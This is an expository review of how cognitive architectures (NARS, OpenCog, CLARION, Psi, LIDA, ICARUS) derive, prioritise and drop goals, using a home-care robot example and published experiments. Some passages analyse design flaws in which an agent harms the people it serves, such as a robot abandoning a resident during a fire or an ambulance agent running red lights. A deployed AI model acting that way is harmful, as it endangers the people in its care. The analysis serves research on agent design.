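The desire-value expresses how desirable an event is to the system. A separate number, the priority, determines how soon the system spends processing time on the goal. In ONA, a goal that comes from outside starts with a priority of 1. Hammer calculates a derived goal's priority by multiplying its expectation by its parent's priority, which gives the cabinet goal a priority of 0.79. *OpenNARS for Applications*, an earlier paper by Hammer and Lofthouse, describes ONA as also lowering the priority of goals that take longer to write in the system's formal language.

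Durability determines how quickly priority fades. ONA regularly multiplies each priority by a durability factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the cabinet goal's priority would fall from 0.79 to 0.28 after ten such steps. Wang describes durability as differing between long-term and short-term goals, but ONA uses the same factors for all goals.

These numbers also determine what the system forgets. ONA keeps its current goals and other events in a queue of fixed size, always takes the items with the highest priority, and evicts the lowest-priority item when it needs space for a new one. An older version chose items at random, with high-priority items more likely to be chosen, so even a minor goal had some chance of being processed.

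Concepts, which hold long-term knowledge about events, have a queue of their own. There the ranking depends on usefulness:

u = number of uses / (time since last use + 1)

usefulness = u / (u + 1)

If the robot has used the concept of the medicine cabinet 20 times, most recently 9 cycles ago, the concept's usefulness is 2/3. After 199 cycles without use, its usefulness falls to 0.09, and another concept may replace it.

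This arrangement lets the robot respond quickly to the smoke alarm. The alarm enters the queue with a priority of 1 and raises the priority of the concept it matches, so the robot's beliefs about smoke become available for inference. The robot can then combine these beliefs with the goal "keep the resident well" to derive the goal of taking the resident outside. But NARS has no goal stack to guarantee that the robot will return to the medicine afterwards. If the emergency produces enough new goals and events, they may push the medicine goal out of the queue.

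An original goal can disappear in the same way. Hahm, Xu and Wang accept that NARS may lose the goals its programmers gave it over a long lifetime, and they suggest entering those goals again at intervals. The robot's developers could have another program send "keep the resident well" every few minutes, but the stability of the top-level goal would then depend on a program outside the reasoning system.

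### Why a derived goal does not depend on its parent

When a visitor hands over the medicine, Soar deletes the plan that depended on the medicine being in the cabinet. NARS has no equivalent step. The goal "the medicine cabinet is open" has its own desire-value and priority, and it stays in the system after the resident has taken the tablet. The robot may still open the cabinet needlessly unless new evidence makes the goal less desirable, the door is already open, or the goal's priority falls far enough.

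Wang chose this design deliberately. He contrasts it with conventional software, in which a subroutine runs only as part of the program that called it and ends when its work is done. One of his reasons is that a system with limited resources cannot always remember how every goal arose and consult that history whenever it processes the goal. In the cabinet example, the desire-value already combines evidence from two goals, and in a larger system it might combine evidence from dozens.

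He also argues that a derived goal may be worth pursuing after its parent has been achieved or abandoned. The cabinet might hold the plasters that the robot will need in the morning. Because its knowledge is incomplete, the robot cannot tell for certain from the status of the medicine goal whether an open cabinet is still useful. Hahm, Xu and Wang add that the belief used to derive a goal may be wrong. The derived goal may fail to help its parent but help another goal, so they want the system to judge it on its own results.

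This argument is stronger for general subgoals, such as keeping the battery charged, than for having the cabinet open, which is useful only briefly. A designer can also keep a partial history, as Soar does with its goal dependency set. Soar's developers found the overhead acceptable.

NARS keeps a limited record of where a derived goal came from. ONA stores each event with a list of the inputs it was derived from and does not combine two items whose lists overlap. This prevents the system from counting the same evidence twice, but does not make the cabinet goal lapse when the medicine goal does.

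A derived goal can become very strong when separate evidence supports it. If the robot has five independent reasons to want the cabinet open, each as strong as the one from the medicine goal, together they provide 13.5 units of evidence. That gives a confidence of 0.93, which is higher than the medicine goal's 0.9. Wang calls it "goal alienation" when a derived goal comes to have little to do with its parent, or even obstructs it, and he considers this unavoidable in an intelligent system.

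An event can also gain value through association. In their course slides, Wang, Hammer and Johansson (2022), in *Operations and Goals*, define the satisfaction of an event roughly as:

satisfaction = 1 − |desire-value − truth-value|

Satisfaction is high when what the system wants matches what it believes to be the case. NARS combines the results of its recent tasks into an overall feeling. According to *Goal and Operation*, it adjusts a concept's desire-value towards this feeling each time the concept becomes active. If the robot usually handles the cabinet on evenings when everything is going well, it may come to favour the cabinet for that reason alone. The adjustment is meant to allow quick reactions when there is no time to reason, but Yudkowsky's causal goal system was meant to prevent desirability from being transferred in this way.

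### Demonstrations and tests

Hahm, Xu and Wang illustrate their account with two simulations. In one, NARS has the single goal of touching a finish line and some background knowledge, including the fact that it can jump. When an obstacle blocks the way, it derives the goal of jumping over it and continues. In the other, NARS controls a car and has two goals, to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears in the road, the second goal provides evidence for braking and against driving, so the car brakes. In Choi's similar example for ICARUS, a programmer assigned each goal's priority by hand, whereas here the preference for braking comes from the system's beliefs, although programmers still supplied those beliefs and both goals. Hahm, Xu and Wang report no success rates or comparisons with other systems, so the car simulation shows that the mechanism can settle a simple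 conflict but not how reliably it does so.

Hammer and Lofthouse gave ONA the task of removing a screw without a screwdriver, along with facts about various objects. It consistently found the solution, which was to melt a toothbrush and reshape it into a tool, within 30 inference steps. The older OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. In another test, ONA watched a user activate two switches and then worked out how to activate a third. It also played the video game Pong for 24 hours with 156.6 hits for every miss, compared with 2.5 for OpenNARS, although ONA's version had a faster ball and an additional command. These results show that ONA can build chains of subgoals and keep working for a day, but each test gave it only one task.

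Hammer later compared ONA with Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Each system played each game ten times.

| Game and measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop command, share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop command, share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
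| Robot in a grid, food items collected | 91 | 87 |

The two systems performed about equally well except in Pong with a stop command, where the difference was large. In that version the bat keeps moving until the player stops it, so the result of an action can depend on an earlier one, whereas Q-learning assumes that only the present situation and action matter. To make the comparison fair, Hammer gave both systems one fixed objective per game and left multiple and changing goals to later work. The experiments therefore support the functions for learning, deduction and choosing an operation, but do not test how NARS pools conflicting desires.

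A more recent benchmark, *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026), uses ONA to run logic problems translated from ordinary language and converts the resulting frequency into one of three answers. It involves only beliefs, not goals.

None of these experiments measures how often a derived goal persists after it stops being useful. A researcher could measure this by giving the robot the medicine goal every evening for a month, then cancelling the prescription and counting how often the robot still opened the cabinet. Repeating the trial with different durability factors would show how much unnecessary activity designers must accept to keep subgoals that may be useful again.

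## How OpenCog pays for subgoals with attention

In the CogPrime design, a subgoal needs resources from its parent before it can lead to any action, and the parent can withdraw them, whereas a derived goal in NARS has its own priority and can outlive its parent. Ben Goertzel and his co-workers have been building CogPrime in the open-source OpenCog software, and many of its ideas come from Goertzel's earlier Novamente system. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013) describes CogPrime's goal system in detail.

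OpenCog stores knowledge in a large graph called the Atomspace. Its nodes and links, called Atoms, each carry numerical weights. One node might represent the medicine cabinet, another the procedure of pulling its handle, and a third the goal "the medicine cabinet is open". Programs called MindAgents work on this shared graph, each with its own task, such as logical inference or learning new procedures.

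*CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) describes the design as only partially implemented. The graph and the mechanism that spreads attention through it were running by 2009, when *Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle, Pitt and colleagues) reported experiments with them. The 2013 book presents the scheme by which goals pay subgoals as a design, without test results.

### Rules that include the context

CogPrime chooses actions using rules of this form:

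Context & Procedure → Goal

Each rule has a strength and a confidence, much like the two numbers NARS attaches to a belief. In the book's running example, an agent builds structures out of toy blocks for a person called Bob, who insists on being obeyed. The agent has a rule that if Bob has asked for something and the agent does it, Bob will be pleased. The rule's strength and confidence are both 0.9. The agent can estimate these numbers from remembered episodes with Bob or infer them from its experience of similar people.

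The context determines which procedure is worth choosing. If the agent wants to surprise Bob and has plenty of time, it might search its memory for structures connected with him. If time is short, it might start on the base of a large structure and decide later what to put on top.

In the full notation, the arrow stands for "attraction", which, like the subtraction in Yudkowsky's formula, compares the goal's chances with and without the procedure. For the home-care robot's goal "the resident takes the evening medicine", the figures might be:

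| Context | Chance if the robot opens the cabinet | Chance if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine is in the cabinet | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The robot is holding the medicine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

When a visitor hands over the medicine, the second context applies, and opening the cabinet no longer has anything to recommend it.

CogPrime finds subgoals in a similar way, by searching for statements that, if true, would make an existing goal more likely to be met. An agent with the goal of experiencing new things might learn that it does so whenever Bob gives it a picture, and adopt "Bob gives me a picture" as a subgoal. It may also learn a false connection, such as that crowing roosters make the sun rise. Goertzel and colleagues expect it to drop such a belief once acting on it fails, as Yudkowsky's AI with the flashing monitor does. Background knowledge about roosters could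 also weaken the belief before the agent acted on it.

### Attention as a currency

Each Atom has two importance values, which the book defines as probabilities:

STI(A) = P(A will be useful in the near future)

LTI(A) = P(A will be useful eventually, in the foreseeable future)

An Atom's short-term importance (STI) guides how much processing it receives, and its long-term importance (LTI) guides whether it stays in memory. On an ordinary evening, the robot's knowledge of first aid should have a low STI but a high LTI.

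Estimating these probabilities accurately would take so much computation that the system would have little left for anything else. OpenCog therefore gives each Atom amounts of two artificial currencies and uses those amounts as rough estimates. Whenever a MindAgent finds an Atom useful, the Atom earns wages from a central bank. Atoms with a high STI also pay rent:

new STI = s − rent + wages

rent = R × max(0, ½ ln(20s / m))

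Here s is the Atom's current STI, m is the highest recent STI of any Atom, and R is a setting. An Atom whose STI is at most m/20 pays no rent. The published wage equation comes from experiments in which MindAgents stimulate k of the n Atoms at a time. Each stimulated Atom receives W/k and each of the others receives W/(n − k), where W is the wage budget.

Suppose the cabinet's node has an STI of 40, the highest recent STI is 100, R is 10, W is 100, and MindAgents stimulate 10 of 1,000 Atoms. The node pays 10.4 in rent. If it is one of the ten stimulated Atoms, it earns 10 and ends the cycle with 39.6. If not, it earns 0.1 and falls to 29.7. Attention therefore soon moves away from things the robot has stopped using.

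STI also spreads between Atoms:

v′ = Dv

In this equation, v lists the STI of every Atom on a scale from 0 to 1, and the matrix D contains the share that each Atom passes to each other Atom. The shares depend on Hebbian links, which record how likely one Atom is to be among the most important when another is. A setting caps the proportion that an Atom can pass on, and the total STI stays the same. *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) describes this method as a crude approximation that takes little computation, and calls computing the best allocation exactly "insanely expensive".

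Because the links record association, STI may spread from the cabinet to the box of plasters beside the medicine. This helps the robot recall things that tend to be relevant together, but the plasters don't help it bring the medicine to the resident. CogPrime therefore uses a separate mechanism to give STI to subgoals.

### Requests for service

CogPrime's top-level goals are called "ubergoals". Programmers supply them, and only very advanced versions of the system would be able to change them. Ubergoals receive currency directly from the central bank, and the programmers can give one greater weight than another by allocating it more currency. Each ubergoal also needs enough long-term importance (LTI) to stay in memory; Goertzel and colleagues write that deleting one by accident would be "sort of a suicide" for the system.

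A subgoal receives a promise of currency, called a request for service. MindAgents working on a goal make the promises and payments that the book attributes to the goal itself. The holder of a promise can redeem it for real currency at any time, and the issuer can withdraw it until then. The sum of the promises an Atom holds is called its "promise".

The total amount of real currency is fixed, but a goal can promise more than it has. If fetching the medicine and asking a visitor to fetch it are alternatives, a medicine goal with 60 units can promise 60 to each. Whichever claims the currency first gets it, and the other promise lapses. If the goal needs two steps, it promises them a shared sum that they must divide between them.

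In the following example, the amounts are invented but the procedure follows the book.

1. The evening dose is due, and the central bank gives the ubergoal "keep the resident well" 100 units of STI currency.
2. The system has a link from "the resident takes the evening medicine" to "keep the resident well". It promises 60 units to the medicine goal, but the ubergoal still holds the money.
3. The medicine goal requires an open cabinet and then a delivery. Both subgoals receive a promise with the condition that cabinet + delivery ≤ 60.
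4. The system selects goals by combining their promise with an estimate of how feasible they are. It selects "the medicine cabinet is open", and looks for a procedure that is likely to succeed without too much effort.
5. The robot is at the cabinet, and a rule states that pulling the handle in this context opens the door. The system puts this procedure into a pool of candidates for execution, and the cabinet goal passes its promise to it.
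6. Pulling the handle costs 15 units. As the procedure runs, it redeems 15 units of its promise. The claim goes back up the chain to the ubergoal, and the money pays for the processing.
7. The door opens. The procedure returns the rest of its promise to the cabinet goal, which receives no further funding. Up to 45 units remain for the delivery.

Step 2 doesn't explain why the medicine goal gets 60 units rather than 30. The 1998 version of ACT-R had a formula for a subgoal's value, but the book has no equivalent formula for the size of a promise. According to the book, the strength and timing of the link between subgoal and parent matter, but rules of thumb determine the amounts.

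The robot can respond to a smoke alarm because the system can withdraw its promises. The system cancels the 60 units promised for the medicine and promises them to "the resident is outside" instead, then renews the medicine promise once the danger has passed. The system cannot recover the 15 units if the robot has already opened the cabinet.

The visitor example exposes a gap in the design. A context rule accounts for what would happen without the procedure, but a promise from a goal to a subgoal requires only a "predictive implication", meaning that the parent goal tends to follow once the subgoal is achieved. When the robot is already holding the medicine, the resident will still probably take it after the cabinet is opened, so this condition, read literally, still allows the medicine goal to fund the cabinet goal. The robot might then pull the handle, because that is still a good way to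 open the door. A developer could close the gap by using attraction for promises as well.

### How much attention and how much worth

The amount of processing a subgoal receives is easily confused with how much its achievement is worth. Goertzel and colleagues want STI to reflect how far an Atom's usefulness responds to attention. A valuable subgoal may need no attention at all. Using the earlier figures for Yudkowsky's rule, in which an open cabinet was worth 72, the two quantities separate like this:

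| Situation | Worth of an open cabinet | Processing it should receive |
|---|---|---|
| The door opens easily | 72 | A little |
| The door is jammed | 72 | A lot |
| A timer opens the door at eight | 72 | None |
| A visitor has brought the medicine | 0 | None |

The jammed door shows why a designer should not measure worth by STI. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) explains that OpenCog's other processes raise the STI of the Atoms they use and find important. The longer the robot works on the door, the more STI the door may gather, even though opening it is worth no more than before. In the last row, the cabinet should receive no processing, but it will keep some STI until rent and spreading use it up.

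An Atom's promise is closer to its worth because promises can come only from the ubergoals, so Goertzel and colleagues treat it as a measure of "goal-related importance". But a promise is really a spending limit, so if two alternatives each hold a promise of 60, achieving both is not worth 120.

The same confusion can affect the top-level goal. An ubergoal's STI represents its urgency and drops to zero when the underlying need is within its target range. CogPrime takes this arrangement from Psi, a psychological theory of motivation. If the developers define the need as the resident's present health, then on an evening when the resident feels fine, "keep the resident well" has no STI to pass to the medicine subgoal, even though the resident's health matters as much as ever and depends on that evening's dose.

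The book suggests that developers can avoid this by creating two ubergoals, such as CurrentHealth and LongTermHealth, from one need and averaging each over a different period. LongTermHealth would keep funding the medicine as long as the robot predicted that missing doses would harm the resident later. The developers would also have to decide how to divide the currency between the two ubergoals. If too much went to CurrentHealth, the robot would put comfort ahead of treatment.

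### Tests of the attention mechanism

The published experiments test whether OpenCog can store and recall patterns by spreading attention. The researchers stimulated groups of nodes to imprint patterns on the network, then gave it altered versions and checked whether it recovered the originals. Its capacity roughly matched that of a Hopfield network (a standard neural model of memory) with the same number of nodes and links, but only when the settings allowed a whole pattern to fit within the focus of attention.

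In another experiment, the patterns were grids of 10 by 10 pixels. The network could store an average of 22.6 patterns before recall failed. Adding ten "key" nodes to represent whole patterns raised this to 26.0, but adding one lowered it to 22.4. In a third set of experiments, the researchers adjusted the link strengths with a more sophisticated learning method. This reduced errors in every trial except one with few nodes and little noise, but it needed too much computation to try on large networks.

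These results show that importance can spread usefully through a small network. Goertzel and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has proved when an Atom's currency will match the probability it is meant to estimate. To test the payment scheme directly, researchers could give a robot several ubergoals, change the situation halfway through a task, and record how much currency still reached subgoals that no longer helped.

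### Hyperon and later work on motivation

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes the successor to the original software. CogPrime remains its "historical default cognitive model", though researchers may use Hyperon for other architectures. The paper still includes economic attention, action selection according to goals and context, and a process that creates, removes and merges subgoals based on the top-level goals.

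Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt the motivational side of OpenCog to agents whose actions are mostly things they say. Such an agent has needs such as competence and reducing uncertainty, and tries to keep each within an acceptable range. The strength of an urge is:

u = ω × φ(gap)

The gap is the distance between the need and its target, φ converts that distance into urgency, and ω is the need's basic importance. When a need is met, its urgency falls but ω stays the same, so the system still records how much the need matters even while it allocates no attention to it. A single currency does not provide this record.

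When a situation is urgent, the agent gives more weight to a quick response to its most pressing need. When it has time, it relies more on comparing possible actions against all its goals. Mikeda and Goertzel combine this with MetaMo, a mathematical framework for keeping motivation stable. MetaMo treats an agent's goals and its style of thinking as one state, which an update F changes as the agent interprets events and makes decisions. It requires that:

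d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here d is the distance between two states and ε is a small allowance. If two states are 10 apart, c is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, applying the same update to both must leave them no more than 8.1 apart. This keeps a small disturbance, such as one odd remark from a user, from growing into a large change in behaviour over a few cycles. An agent that meets this condition could still settle steadily on a poor balance between its needs.

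## How drives and context decide which goal matters now

CogPrime's programmers write its ubergoals into the system. CLARION, Psi and MicroPsi instead have a set of drives at the top, from which the agent forms its goals. A home-care robot of this type might have drives to care for people, avoid danger and keep its battery charged. Its developers would rely on these three drives together to keep the resident well, rather than writing that goal into the system.

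Ron Sun, CLARION's principal designer, argued for this two-layer design in *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (2009). Drives are implicit, so the agent cannot readily access them when it reasons. Goals are explicit, and the agent can generate them as it meets different situations. *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, a set of course slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, adds that several drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues only one goal at a time. Drives are also less specific than goals, so the robot's drive to care for people does not specify tablets or cabinets.

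### CLARION's drives and their strengths

Wilson and colleagues divide the built-in drives into two groups. Low-level drives are mostly physical, and include getting food, water and sleep and avoiding physical danger. High-level drives are mostly social, and include affiliation, achievement, fairness, curiosity and nurturance (the drive to look after others). An agent can also acquire derived drives through conditioning or instruction.

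The general formula for the strength of a drive, ds, is:

ds = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus measures how strongly the present situation bears on the drive. The deficit measures how far the need is from satisfaction, or how sensitive this particular agent is to it. The gain scales their product, and the baseline is the strength that remains when there is no stimulus. The slides give four examples:

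| Drive | Strength |
|---|---|
| Food | 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit) |
| Avoiding physical danger | 0.98 × stimulus × certainty |
| Affiliation and belongingness | 0.50 × stimulus × deficit + 0.20 |
| Recognition and achievement | 0.40 × stimulus × deficit + 0.10 |

In the danger formula, the agent's certainty that the danger is real replaces the deficit. The food formula has an extra term because a stimulus of 0 would otherwise cancel the deficit. Without that term, an agent with no food in sight would be no hungrier after a day without eating than after a meal.

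The robot's charge drive can use the food formula. With the battery at 20 per cent, the deficit is 0.8. If the charging station is out of sight, the drive has a strength of 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.23. If the robot passes the station and the stimulus rises from 0.30 to 0.9, the strength triples to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.68. Wilson and colleagues want this effect because an agent should take opportunities as they arise.

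### How CLARION chooses a goal

CLARION's metacognitive subsystem, which monitors and adjusts the other parts, turns drive strengths into a goal. It calculates the strength gs of each candidate goal by adding up the contributions of all the drives:

gs = Σ relevance × ds

The relevance of a goal to a drive is a measure of how well that goal has served the drive in the past.

Suppose it is eight in the evening, the dose is due and the battery is at 60 per cent. Wilson and colleagues publish no numbers for nurturance, so this example uses those for affiliation, with a stimulus of 0.9 and a deficit of 0.8. When the smoke alarm sounds, the danger stimulus rises from 0 to 1, and the robot is 90 per cent certain the danger is real.

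| Drive | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Avoiding danger | 0 | 0.98 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.88 |
| Nurturance | 0.50 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.20 = 0.56 | 0.56 |

With some invented relevance figures, the candidate goals then have these strengths:

| Goal | Relevance to charge | Relevance to danger | Relevance to nurturance | Strength before | Strength after |
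|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resident takes the evening medicine | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The robot is at the charging station | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The robot has taken the resident outside | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| The robot has gone outside alone | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

The robot interrupts the medicine goal and takes the resident outside. Once the danger has passed, the danger drive falls back to 0 and the medicine goal is again the strongest. CLARION doesn't need a record of the interrupted goal, because the unmet need produces it again.

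In the last row of the table, the robot stays with the resident only because nurturance adds 0.28 to that goal. CLARION's danger drive protects the agent itself, and leaving alone serves that drive better than helping a slow-moving resident to the door. Wilson and colleagues also describe winner-take-all, a simpler method in which the agent picks the strongest drive and then the goal that serves it best. With these numbers, a robot using that method would leave the resident behind. Wilson and colleagues prefer the summing method, which they call balance of interests.

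CLARION can also choose a goal at random, with stronger goals more likely to be chosen. In *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control* (Gomez and Sun, 2024), the chance of choosing a goal is proportional to e^(gs/τ), where gs is the goal's strength and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot would take the resident outside 73 per cent of the time and leave without the resident 26 per cent. At 0.01, it would almost never leave without the resident.

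The visitor who brings the medicine is a harder case for this method. The dose is still due, so the nurturance drive stays the same. If relevance reflects only past evenings, the goal "the medicine cabinet is open" stays just as relevant even though the robot already has the tablet. The robot will drop that goal only if relevance also depends on the current situation.

CLARION can keep its explicit goals on a stack, which Wilson and colleagues consider too idealised, or in a list, where goals compete and their activation fades with time, much as in ACT-R. It learns the value of a subgoal through rewards. The metacognitive subsystem produces a reward by comparing the current state with the current goal, in light of the active drives, and Q-learning passes that reward back to earlier actions. CLARION can derive the reward from the drives, whereas in Soar a programmer has to write the rules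 that create it.

### Drives that weaken as the agent satisfies them

A drive's deficit shrinks as the agent satisfies the drive, which makes sense for hunger but can be dangerous for care. Suppose the robot has spent the afternoon looking after the resident, so its nurturance deficit is 0.2 instead of 0.8. The drive's strength is then 0.50 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.20 = 0.29. Because the earlier care has weakened the drive, taking the resident outside scores only 0.76 when the alarm sounds. Leaving without the resident still scores 0.79, so the robot would abandon them.

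Gomez and Sun use shrinking deficits to model mental fatigue. They simulated an experiment in which some participants had to ignore distracting words in a video before their memory was tested. In the model, the achievement drive weakens faster in that group, so the simulated participants rely less on deliberate control and their memory suffers. The human participants who had to ignore the words also scored lower than the others, with 32.9 against 34.7 on one test and 34.9 against 38.3 on another, but Gomez and Sun report that neither difference was statistically significant. They also set the faster decline by hand and did not try to fit the model to the data quantitatively, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism could produce such an effect.

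### When a difficult target makes performance worse

A developer or user can still give a drive-based agent a goal from outside, but the goal can affect behavior only through the agent's drives. *The Effects of Performance Motivation*, by Brooks, Wilson and Sun, uses CLARION to explain an experiment in which such a goal did harm.

Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman asked people to land simulated aircraft. A new plane arrived about every seven seconds, and participants moved it down through three levels of a holding pattern, then chose a runway that suited the weather and aircraft type. They earned 50 points for each landing and lost 10 for breaking a rule and 100 for a crash. Before the trials, they learned the keystrokes but not the rules. Kanfer and Ackerman told one group to do their best and gave the other a target of 2,200 points, which they expected only a tenth of participants could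 reach. Participants with the target landed fewer aircraft than those told to do their best, whether their general ability was high or low.

Brooks and colleagues propose the following explanation.

1. The target acts as a strong stimulus to the participant's drives.
2. In people who doubt that they can reach it, the target mainly strengthens a drive to avoid failure, which they experience as anxiety.
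3. Anxiety shifts their decisions from learned habits to deliberate rule-following.
4. They don't yet have good rules for the task, and deliberate control also slows the learning of habits, so they land fewer aircraft.

To test this, Brooks and colleagues built agents that combined a neural network, which learned habits from reward, with a few explicit rules about which moves were possible. Twenty agents in each condition completed ten trials of 175 decisions each, the first four of which counted as training. Agents with the difficult target used the explicit rules for 20 per cent of their decisions, compared with 5 per cent for agents without it.

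The agents with the target landed fewer aircraft in both the high-ability and low-ability groups, as the human participants had. They also crashed a comparable number, 7.9 per trial on average. But people learned faster than the agents in the early trials. The agents came close to landing as many aircraft as people did only after extra training between trials, in which the network replayed random moments from the previous trial. Brooks and colleagues could compare the agents with people only qualitatively because the original data were no longer available.

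Brooks and colleagues also left drives out of the simulation, entering the figures of 20 and 5 per cent directly instead of calculating them from drive strengths. The results therefore support the claim that too much deliberate control can slow learning in this task, but the simulation did not test whether a difficult goal changes the drives as CLARION predicts. It also left out another of Kanfer and Ackerman's conditions, in which participants learned the rules beforehand and the target did not do the same harm.

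### Needs and expected success in Psi

Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, from which CogPrime took its account of urgency, also starts from needs. *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The life of Psi"), by Dörner, Schaub and Detje, describes a simulated steam engine that lives on an island with 45 locations. It needs water and fuel, and has to avoid damage from falling rocks. It also has three needs for information: certainty, competence and affiliation (acceptance by others). *PSI* (2013), a later account in English, uses five basic human needs.

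Dörner and colleagues picture each need as a tank with a target level. A motivator adds up the signals for how far the level is below the target, and its activity is the logarithm of that sum. The activity therefore depends on both the size of the shortfall and how long it has lasted. A shortfall of 5 units per time step gives an activity of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 after two steps and ln 500 ≈ 6.2 after a hundred.

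A goal in Psi is a situation in which the agent can satisfy a need, such as a place where it once found water. The agent learns these links from experience. When several needs are active, it chooses between them by their motive strength:

motive strength = strength of the need × expected chance of success

This resembles Yudkowsky's multiplication of value by probability, but the logarithm changes the results. Suppose the robot's shortfall of charge has reached 500 units, and furniture blocks the way to the charging station, so its chance of success is 0.3. Its need for certainty has a shortfall of only 10 units, and it has a 0.9 chance of satisfying that need by examining a new ornament. The motive strengths are 6.2 × 0.3 = 1.9 for charging and 2.3 × 0.9 = 2.1 for the ornament, so the robot examines the ornament, although its shortfall of charge is fifty times as large. Dörner and colleagues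 suggest that a designer could give survival needs more weight than needs for information. Doubling the weight of the charge need would raise its motive strength to 3.7.

*MicroPsi* (Bach, Bauer and Vuine, 2007) turned the theory into a software framework for building agents. In it, an urge is the signal from an unmet need, and a motive is an urge combined with a goal that would satisfy it. Every goal is either a situation that satisfies an urge or a step towards such a situation.

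Later versions of MicroPsi separate the strength of an urge from its urgency, which depends on how much time is left to act:

urge = weight × (1 − satisfaction)²

urgency = weight × ((k − time left) / k)²

Here k is the time before the deadline at which urgency starts to rise. If the resident feels fine, the need for the resident's health might be 95 per cent satisfied, and with a weight of 1 the urge is only 0.0025. But if k is 60 minutes and the robot has 15 minutes left to give the dose, the urgency is 0.56, so the approaching deadline can prompt the robot to act even though its urge is close to zero. CogPrime needed a separate ubergoal for long-term health to get the same result.

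Needs in Psi also change how carefully an agent plans. In an episode Dörner and colleagues describe, the steam engine badly needs water and cannot recall the way to it. It tries routes almost at random, and falling rocks damage it at a place it had already learned to avoid. Bach and colleagues attribute such changes to modulators, settings that control, for example, how widely and deeply the agent searches its memory when planning. A designer of a home robot would have to make sure a strong urge did not stop the robot from checking the label on the tablet box.

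Bach and colleagues report that Dörner's group successfully compared its emotional model with human behaviour in complex problem-solving tasks. They also describe Dörner's theory as largely qualitative, and say that his programs leave too many details open for other researchers to experiment with them. Their MicroPsi agents implement only part of the theory.

### Staying with a goal long enough to finish it

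If an agent always pursues its strongest motive, small changes can make it switch back and forth without finishing anything. With its battery at 20 per cent, the CLARION robot would turn aside each time it passed the charging station, because seeing the station raises the charging goal's strength to 0.62, above the medicine goal's 0.45. If a closing door then hid the station, the charging goal's strength would drop to 0.21 and the robot would turn back to the medicine.

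CLARION prevents this by giving the current goal a bonus. With a bonus of 0.2, the medicine goal has a strength of 0.65, and the robot walks past the station. Taking the resident outside still scores 0.90 after the alarm, so the bonus does not stop the robot from responding to an emergency. Psi uses a selection threshold for the same purpose, so a competing motive must exceed the current one by more than the threshold. Bach and colleagues let the threshold vary with the urgency of the current need. Both are simple forms of commitment, a rule for how long an agent keeps a goal before reconsidering it.

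Aaron Sloman proposed an earlier device of this kind, which acts before goals are compared. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) explain that even considering a new goal takes resources that the agent may need for its current work. Each new goal therefore has an "insistence", a quick, rough estimate of its importance and urgency, and a filter blocks goals whose insistence is below a variable threshold. While the robot measures out a dose, the threshold could be set to block the goal of tidying but admit the goal of responding to a smoke alarm. Sloman accepts that the filter will make mistakes, because a reliable estimate would use the resources that the filter protects.

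### Feelings as motivators in LIDA

LIDA, an architecture from Stan Franklin's research group, uses feelings where CLARION and Psi use drives. In *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents*, McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020) count emotions among these feelings and build the feelings into LIDA's repeating cycle of perception and action. The feelings motivate the agent over several time scales. The simplest mechanism is the alarm, and more complex ones include appraisal of a situation, attraction and aversion, and deliberate planning. The home-care robot could use an alarm to respond to smoke, and planning to work out how to persuade a reluctant resident to take a tablet.

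Bach and colleagues treat an emotion in Psi as a pattern in the settings of the modulators, together with pleasure or distress and the state of the cognitive urges. Fear changes how a Psi agent perceives and plans, but the motive to escape comes from the agent's need to avoid damage, whereas in LIDA the fear itself can be the motivator.

### Goals nominated by rules

ICARUS adapts its goals to the situation without using drives. On every cycle, Choi's extension compares the conditions attached to its stored goals with the agent's current beliefs, nominates the goals whose conditions match, and ranks them by priority. It withdraws a goal by not nominating it on the next cycle.

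Choi demonstrated the extension in a driving simulator. In one run, the car's only goal for the first ten cycles was to cruise in its lane. On the eleventh, another car blocked its way, and ICARUS nominated the goal of getting clear of that car. The agent steered into the next lane and accelerated when its speed dropped. By cycle 20, the goal of getting clear had disappeared. The extension can also nominate a separate goal for each of several pedestrians, whereas the older version could attend to only one.

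In another demonstration, ICARUS adjusts a goal's priority by multiplying its default priority by the degree to which its condition holds, from 0 to 1. An ambulance has the goal of obeying traffic signals, with a default priority of 2, on the condition that there is no emergency. Its goal of cruising has a fixed priority of 1.

| Emergency level (out of 10) | Degree to which "no emergency" holds | Priority of obeying signals | Behaviour |
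|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Stops at red lights |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Stops at red lights |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Drives through red lights |

Obeying signals ranks below cruising once the emergency level rises above 5, so in effect the ambulance may run red lights above that level. This rule follows from the two priorities and the way ICARUS measures partial matches; the programmer never wrote it. Changing the priority of cruising from 1 to 1.5, perhaps to make the car less hesitant in traffic, would lower this threshold to 2.5.

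Choi did not measure performance in either scenario because, he argues, numerical results would not represent such a high-level ability well. He instead compares how the old and new versions behave and how easy they are to program. The demonstrations show that a few priorities and conditions can produce plausible changes of goal, but they do not show how often the ranking would be wrong in situations the programmer did not plan for.

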